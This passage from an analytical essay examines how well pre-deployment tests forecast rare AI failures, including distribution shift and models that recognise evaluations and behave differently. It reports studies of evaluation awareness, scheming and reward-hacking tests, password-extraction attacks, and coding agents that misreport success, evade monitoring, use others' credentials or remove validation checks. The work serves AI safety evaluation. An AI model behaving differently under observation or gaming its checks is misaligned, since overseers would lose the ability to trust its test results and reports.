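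Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, since this is only a little further along a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold extrapolation, over a thousand times further than their forecasts of the highest probability. A slight bend in the line would cause a larger error at that distance.

### What evidence the method uses

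When a failure has never occurred in testing, both the narrowest-class rule and partial pooling can use only results without that failure. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to a failure, including those that produced none. In that respect, their method follows Carnap's requirement to use all the relevant evidence.

All the queries affect the ranking, but only the ten highest scores determine the line. The log-normal baseline uses every score directly and does worse, because the many ordinary queries shape its estimate of the few dangerous ones. Letting 8,000 chats outweigh the long tool tasks carries the same risk.

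Repeated runs of a single query form about the narrowest reference class evaluators can use. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Even a precise result for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a close paraphrase, and evaluators need to know how risk varies across queries.

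### When the tests lack a risky kind of query

The main objection is that a line fitted to one mix of queries may be a poor guide to another. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they say they didn't study cases where the distributions differ. The covariate shift corrections described earlier can't correct for the difference if the tests contain no queries of the risky kind.

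A small test set can miss rare behaviour even when it is drawn from the same mix of queries as deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into random noise, error from any bend in the line, and error from rare kinds of query that happened not to appear in the tests. The last error always makes the forecast too low, because the line describes only the common kinds of query.

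One experiment tested eleven language models on real prompts that the WildChat data set marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Test and deployment prompts came from the same pool. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. The test sets were small and the behaviour was only one word long, but the prompts were real.

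Schwarzer and Niekum also deliberately changed the mix of prompts between testing and deployment. They told a small model to keep a password secret and measured how likely various prompts were to extract it. When test and deployment prompts came from the same mix, the forecasts had a root-mean-square error of a factor of about 57. When the test prompts all came from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the error rose to a factor of about 5,200, and the forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases. This is direct evidence for the objection, although the researchers chose an unusually unfavourable split.

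Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every question would have had rewordings in both.

Checking that the mix of tasks in testing resembles the mix in deployment may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even if the overall difference between them is arbitrarily small, the forecast can be badly wrong for a large enough deployment. Suppose two in every million deployment tasks are of a new kind, on which the coding agent always commits a violation. An evaluator who read 10,000 logged requests would have only a 2% chance of finding such a task, but a million uses would have an 86% chance of including at least one.

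Adding a fixed safety margin to every forecast isn't reliable either. On several other WildChat measures, including response length, the forecasts were too high on average, probably because those scores approach a ceiling while the forecast line keeps rising.

Evaluators can do better if they can defend a limit on how much deployment differs from the tests. Suppose tasks above any high risk score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the tests. Schwarzer and Niekum show that evaluators can then allow for the shift by forecasting for ten times as many uses. In the invented example, the forecast for a million database tasks would rise from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 6. This makes the assumption about deployment explicit, though the fitted line could still be wrong.

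Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, explicitly state a different assumption, the share of users who are attackers. When that share was at least 1 in 1,000, their estimates of how often attacks would get past a model's safeguards had an average error of 2.6%. The reference values used to measure that error were uncertain by about 28%, so the true accuracy is unclear. A developer would still have to estimate the share of attackers and what they will try.

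Better sampling is another option, because deployment simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues suggest including more conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling.

### Changing the model, and testing agents

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its riskiest responses are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, and it worked about as well when the test and deployment prompts came from different families. But in that case the training used samples of the deployment prompts, so the result doesn't show that the method can handle a shift nobody anticipated.

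Training against a risk score can also damage a model. In the first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved but the models stopped giving usable replies, and most of the replies checked consisted of asterisks. With a gentler version of the training, the models could still answer normally and the squared error fell by a factor of about three.

Schwarzer and Niekum's only test on an agent used a small neural network that moves through a grid and has to avoid traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so most test sets of 96 layouts had none, while deployment sets of 1,920 had about three. Training the network reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. This shows that the method can apply to sequences of actions, but Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate the exact risk of each layout, which nobody can do for a task with hundreds of commands on a live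 database.

The coding agent's ten database runs are far too few, since the ten highest scores would be all of them. Running 1,000 different database tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, nearly 500 times as many as all the long tool runs in the suite. Even then, the estimate would be rough for any task with a violation probability below about 1%. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries unlikely to be among the riskiest, to save effort. Deliberately making the agent less safe, as Angell and colleagues do with chat models, would require fewer runs, but the evaluators would have to use a disposable copy of the database.

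## When the model can tell a test from real use

Running 1,000 database tasks 100 times each would measure the coding agent's risk only if the agent behaved in those runs as it would for a customer. If it acts differently when it recognises a test, recognition is a relevant feature in Salmon's sense, as task length is. A test it recognises then falls outside the narrowest relevant class for the customer's task, no matter how closely the test's files and commands match the customer's.

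Suppose a monitor reads the agent's reasoning in the 200 long runs on other systems and finds that the agent recognised a test in 150 of them. Three of the eight violations happened in those 150 runs, a rate of 2%, and five in the other 50, a rate of 10%. If recognition made no difference, five or more violations would occur in the 50 unrecognised runs only about 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who expects the agent to treat the customer's work as real should therefore start from 10% instead of the overall 4%. A thousand more recognised runs would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't improve the 10% estimate.

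Recognition might still not be the cause. The agent may have recognised the more artificial tasks, and those may also have been easier. To find out, evaluators need to give the agent the same task with and without the signs of a test.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, name the quantity that such a comparison would measure. They take one task and present it in two kinds of context, where the context includes the instructions, the tools and the format. One kind looks like a test and the other like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is the difference between the rates of some behaviour in the two:

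ED = *P*(test) − *P*(deployment)

Evaluators can calculate the differential for a single task or average it over many. Each behaviour has its own differential, so no single figure describes a model. Graders must score both contexts in the same way, since a stricter grader in one would create a difference. The definition covers any change in behaviour between the contexts, whatever the cause, even if the model doesn't recognise which context it is in.

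In a hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test result seemed to support it. Other claims depend less on the differential. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, and an upper limit on the deployment rate still holds if evaluators know that the tests make the behaviour more likely than real use does. If nobody can build a realistic version of the task, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the differential as undetermined.

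Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide the differential by the standard deviation of the scores, so that different behaviours can be compared. In the scheming example this gives about −0.6. The measure can mislead when a behaviour is rare. If violations rose from 0.1% in tests to 1% in deployment, the result would be only −0.12, smaller in magnitude than the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call small, even though violations had become ten times as common. They advise reporting the raw difference too, which is the more important figure for the coding agent.

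They prove that an average over tests and real use cannot reveal how a model's behaviour differs between the two. One model might always show a behaviour in tests and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. With equal numbers of each context, both models average 50%. An ordinary test suite provides even less information about the difference, because it contains no deployment contexts.

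Evaluators can look for the differential through four layers of evidence.

| Evidence | What evaluators observe | Access they need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Different rates on the same tasks in the two contexts | Ordinary access to the model | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Verbalised recognition | Statements that this is a test | Outputs, and reasoning if visible | Misses recognition that the model doesn't mention |
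| Latent recognition | Internal activity that represents a test | Usually the developer's cooperation | Doesn't show that behaviour changed |
| Sensitivity to cues | Changes in behaviour when evaluators remove one sign of a test at a time | Ordinary access and many runs | Can miss cues that work in combination |

Vishwarupe and colleagues put behaviour first because safety claims are about what a model does and outsiders can measure that. They propose auditing a model by replaying test tasks in realistic contexts, then publishing the original claim beside whatever weaker claim the results still support. They haven't run such an audit or made any new measurements, but they have applied the scheme to public reports.

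In one of those reports, Anthropic used a method for reading a model's internal activity and found signs that the model recognized a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic didn't report how the model behaved on matched tasks in real use, so the differential could be large or zero, and positive or negative.

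A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research comes closest to measuring how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. The model took covert actions more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. This is good evidence that awareness affected the scores. But a test with that reasoning suppressed may still differ from deployment in other ways.

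### How often models recognise tests

In 2025, models could distinguish tests from real use, but imperfectly. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts. All the models labeled transcripts as tests too often.

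In their deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each finished transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation or from real traffic. They also used a monitor to search the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which OpenAI had defined in a March 2026 post as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A model that reasons about how a task is graded is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether the task is a test.

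| Source of transcripts | Classed as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Real deployment | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

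Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Two private capability tests that are not in the table also had detection rates of about 99%.

The detection rates show that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it worked. A copy of the model that judged the transcripts classed nearly every AIME transcript as an evaluation, but the model never mentioned an alignment test while solving the problems. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

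The 26.8% rate for scheming tests depends heavily on one set of scenarios about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. The model mentioned a test in 44% of those 6,000. The published figures give a combined rate of about 1.8% for the other scheming tests. That is still around 100 times the rate in real use, but evaluators shouldn't apply the 26.8% to every alignment test.

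Simulated conversations came close to real ones on all three measures. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, and a newer model might detect that another model wrote the previous replies. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 offer some reassurance. When it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, mentions of an evaluation appeared in its reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 in real use.

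Counting such statements can misrepresent the trend. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The share of interactions in which the model disclosed this awareness fell from 11% to 2.3%, so an evaluator who relied on disclosure alone would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths.

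Measurements also go out of date quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Newer models may therefore recognize a test environment as artificial even if it looked realistic to earlier ones.

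### How behaviour changes

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use of OpenAI's Codex. All six did worse in the test, although the obvious worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test, and might do so strategically. The difference ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

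The models also mentioned being in an evaluation far more often in the test, in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. But when Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly, so recognition may not explain the models' carelessness. Telling the agent what the evaluation measured raised its performance if the stated objective was correct and lowered it if the objective was wrong.

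The models' own guesses about the test fit this explanation. Infobae reports that agents succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the task. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one has a reason to ignore it. So the tests that a model recognises as tests aren't a homogeneous class either, and evaluators who sort runs only by recognition would average two very different success rates.

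This comes closest to a direct estimate of the Evaluation Differential, but the real cases were comparable to the tests, not identical, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Hsu and Arnesen studied one kind of decision, and six models are too few to show that the gap has the same direction elsewhere.

A small experiment on Anthropic's models points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, and the rate for Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one obviously artificial environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Both versions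 of the task were tests, so the 27-point drop for Fable 5.2 measures the effect of the label, and the difference between tests and real use could be larger or smaller.

Knowing how often test awareness affects a model's choices isn't enough to correct a measured rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which readings of internal activity connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post's complaint is that Anthropic said little or nothing about which way those choices changed, or by how much.

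That omission leaves a forecast with a wide range. If awareness affected 43% of the coding agent's 200 long runs, or 86 of them, the agent might have committed a violation in all 86 without it. If the eight observed violations were all in the other runs, the rate without awareness would be 47%. If all eight instead happened because the agent misread the test, that rate would be 0%. Evaluators who know only the 43% can't narrow the range further.

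### Replies from the three approaches

Someone who prefers the tests closest to deployment will ask for tests made from real use. Deployment simulation works well for ordinary chat, since GPT-5.2 classed simulated and real conversations as evaluations about equally often. It is less convincing for agents. OpenAI accepts that models can detect deployment simulation, like other tests, because simulated tools may respond inconsistently. An agent working on a restored copy of the customer's database might also notice that nobody else is changing the records.

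Evaluators could also discard every run in which the agent wrote that it was being tested. In the invented split, that would leave five violations in 50 runs, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. This estimate is imprecise, and it would still include any runs where the agent recognised the test without mentioning it.

Under the total-evidence approach, evaluators keep the recognised runs but give them less weight, by an amount that depends on what each hypothesis predicts. In the earlier example, the engineer expected a violation rate of 8% on production databases and the colleague expected 2%. Fifty clean database runs would normally shift the odds towards the colleague's estimate by a factor of about 24. But if the agent recognises 40 of the tests, and both people expect the same violation rate in those, only the other ten runs distinguish between the two estimates, and the factor falls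 to 1.9.

Training history can help set these weights, though it's often ambiguous. OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests in which its o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that focused on capabilities and included no training on alignment tests. Between the end of that stage and release, metagaming in a scenario about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped putting its reasoning about oversight into words. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell these apart.

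Monitoring after release largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of them. This is useful background on coding agents in general for the customer with the database, but it describes agents already in use. OpenAI notes that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action hide what the model would have done next.

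OpenAI also gives a lot of computing power to auditor agents that search for failures, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks. As with a red team's tests, the number of failures they find doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

The correction approach needs the differential itself, since the deployment rate is the test rate minus the differential. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, a change in behaviour under test conditions puts a marker on the violation, and test results alone can't remove the marker. A developer would have to estimate the differential from earlier models whose behaviour in real use it has already seen. This looks unreliable on the results so far, because the effect varies widely between models. If a developer corrected all six of Hsu and Arnesen's models by 23.8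 points, the middle of the range, the correction would be wrong by 13.6 points for the models at either end. A correction for Fable 5.2 based on peralice's result for Fable 5.1 would have allowed for a 4-point effect, but the actual effect was 27 points.

Someone must also decide what counts as ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone chooses the realistic contexts, the audit will reproduce the information imbalance it was meant to fix. They want independent auditors, or the institutions that will use the model, to be able to contest the choice. The database customer would be well placed to do this because it knows its own tasks.

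### How much assurance tests can give

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which could make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by building scenarios from real internal transcripts, but admits that its methods for measuring models' awareness of being tested are imperfect.

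A commentary on OpenAI's latest models, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepts that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in practice. But it argues that Astra's better test scores are weak evidence of better alignment, because Astra is highly aware of evaluations. It asks OpenAI to say "better on the evals" if that is what it means. The request is fair, but it applies more to statements about a model's general character than to forecasts of a specific behaviour, because developers can check those forecasts after release.

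A test can still be informative when the model recognises it. A maths exam measures mathematical ability even when the student knows it's an exam, and GPT-5.2's reasoning on AIME gave little sign that awareness affected its answers. If the model recognises the test in only some runs, the other runs are still useful evidence, provided their tasks are typical. A failure in a recognised test also proves that the model can fail in that way, even if the test overstates how often, as with the ignored warnings.

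A test that gets the rates wrong may still rank models correctly. OpenAI reports that in Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use. A ranking is less useful for judging the size of an improvement, as peralice's figures illustrate. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1 in both versions of the task, but the gap was 23 points without the line about testing and 46 points with it.
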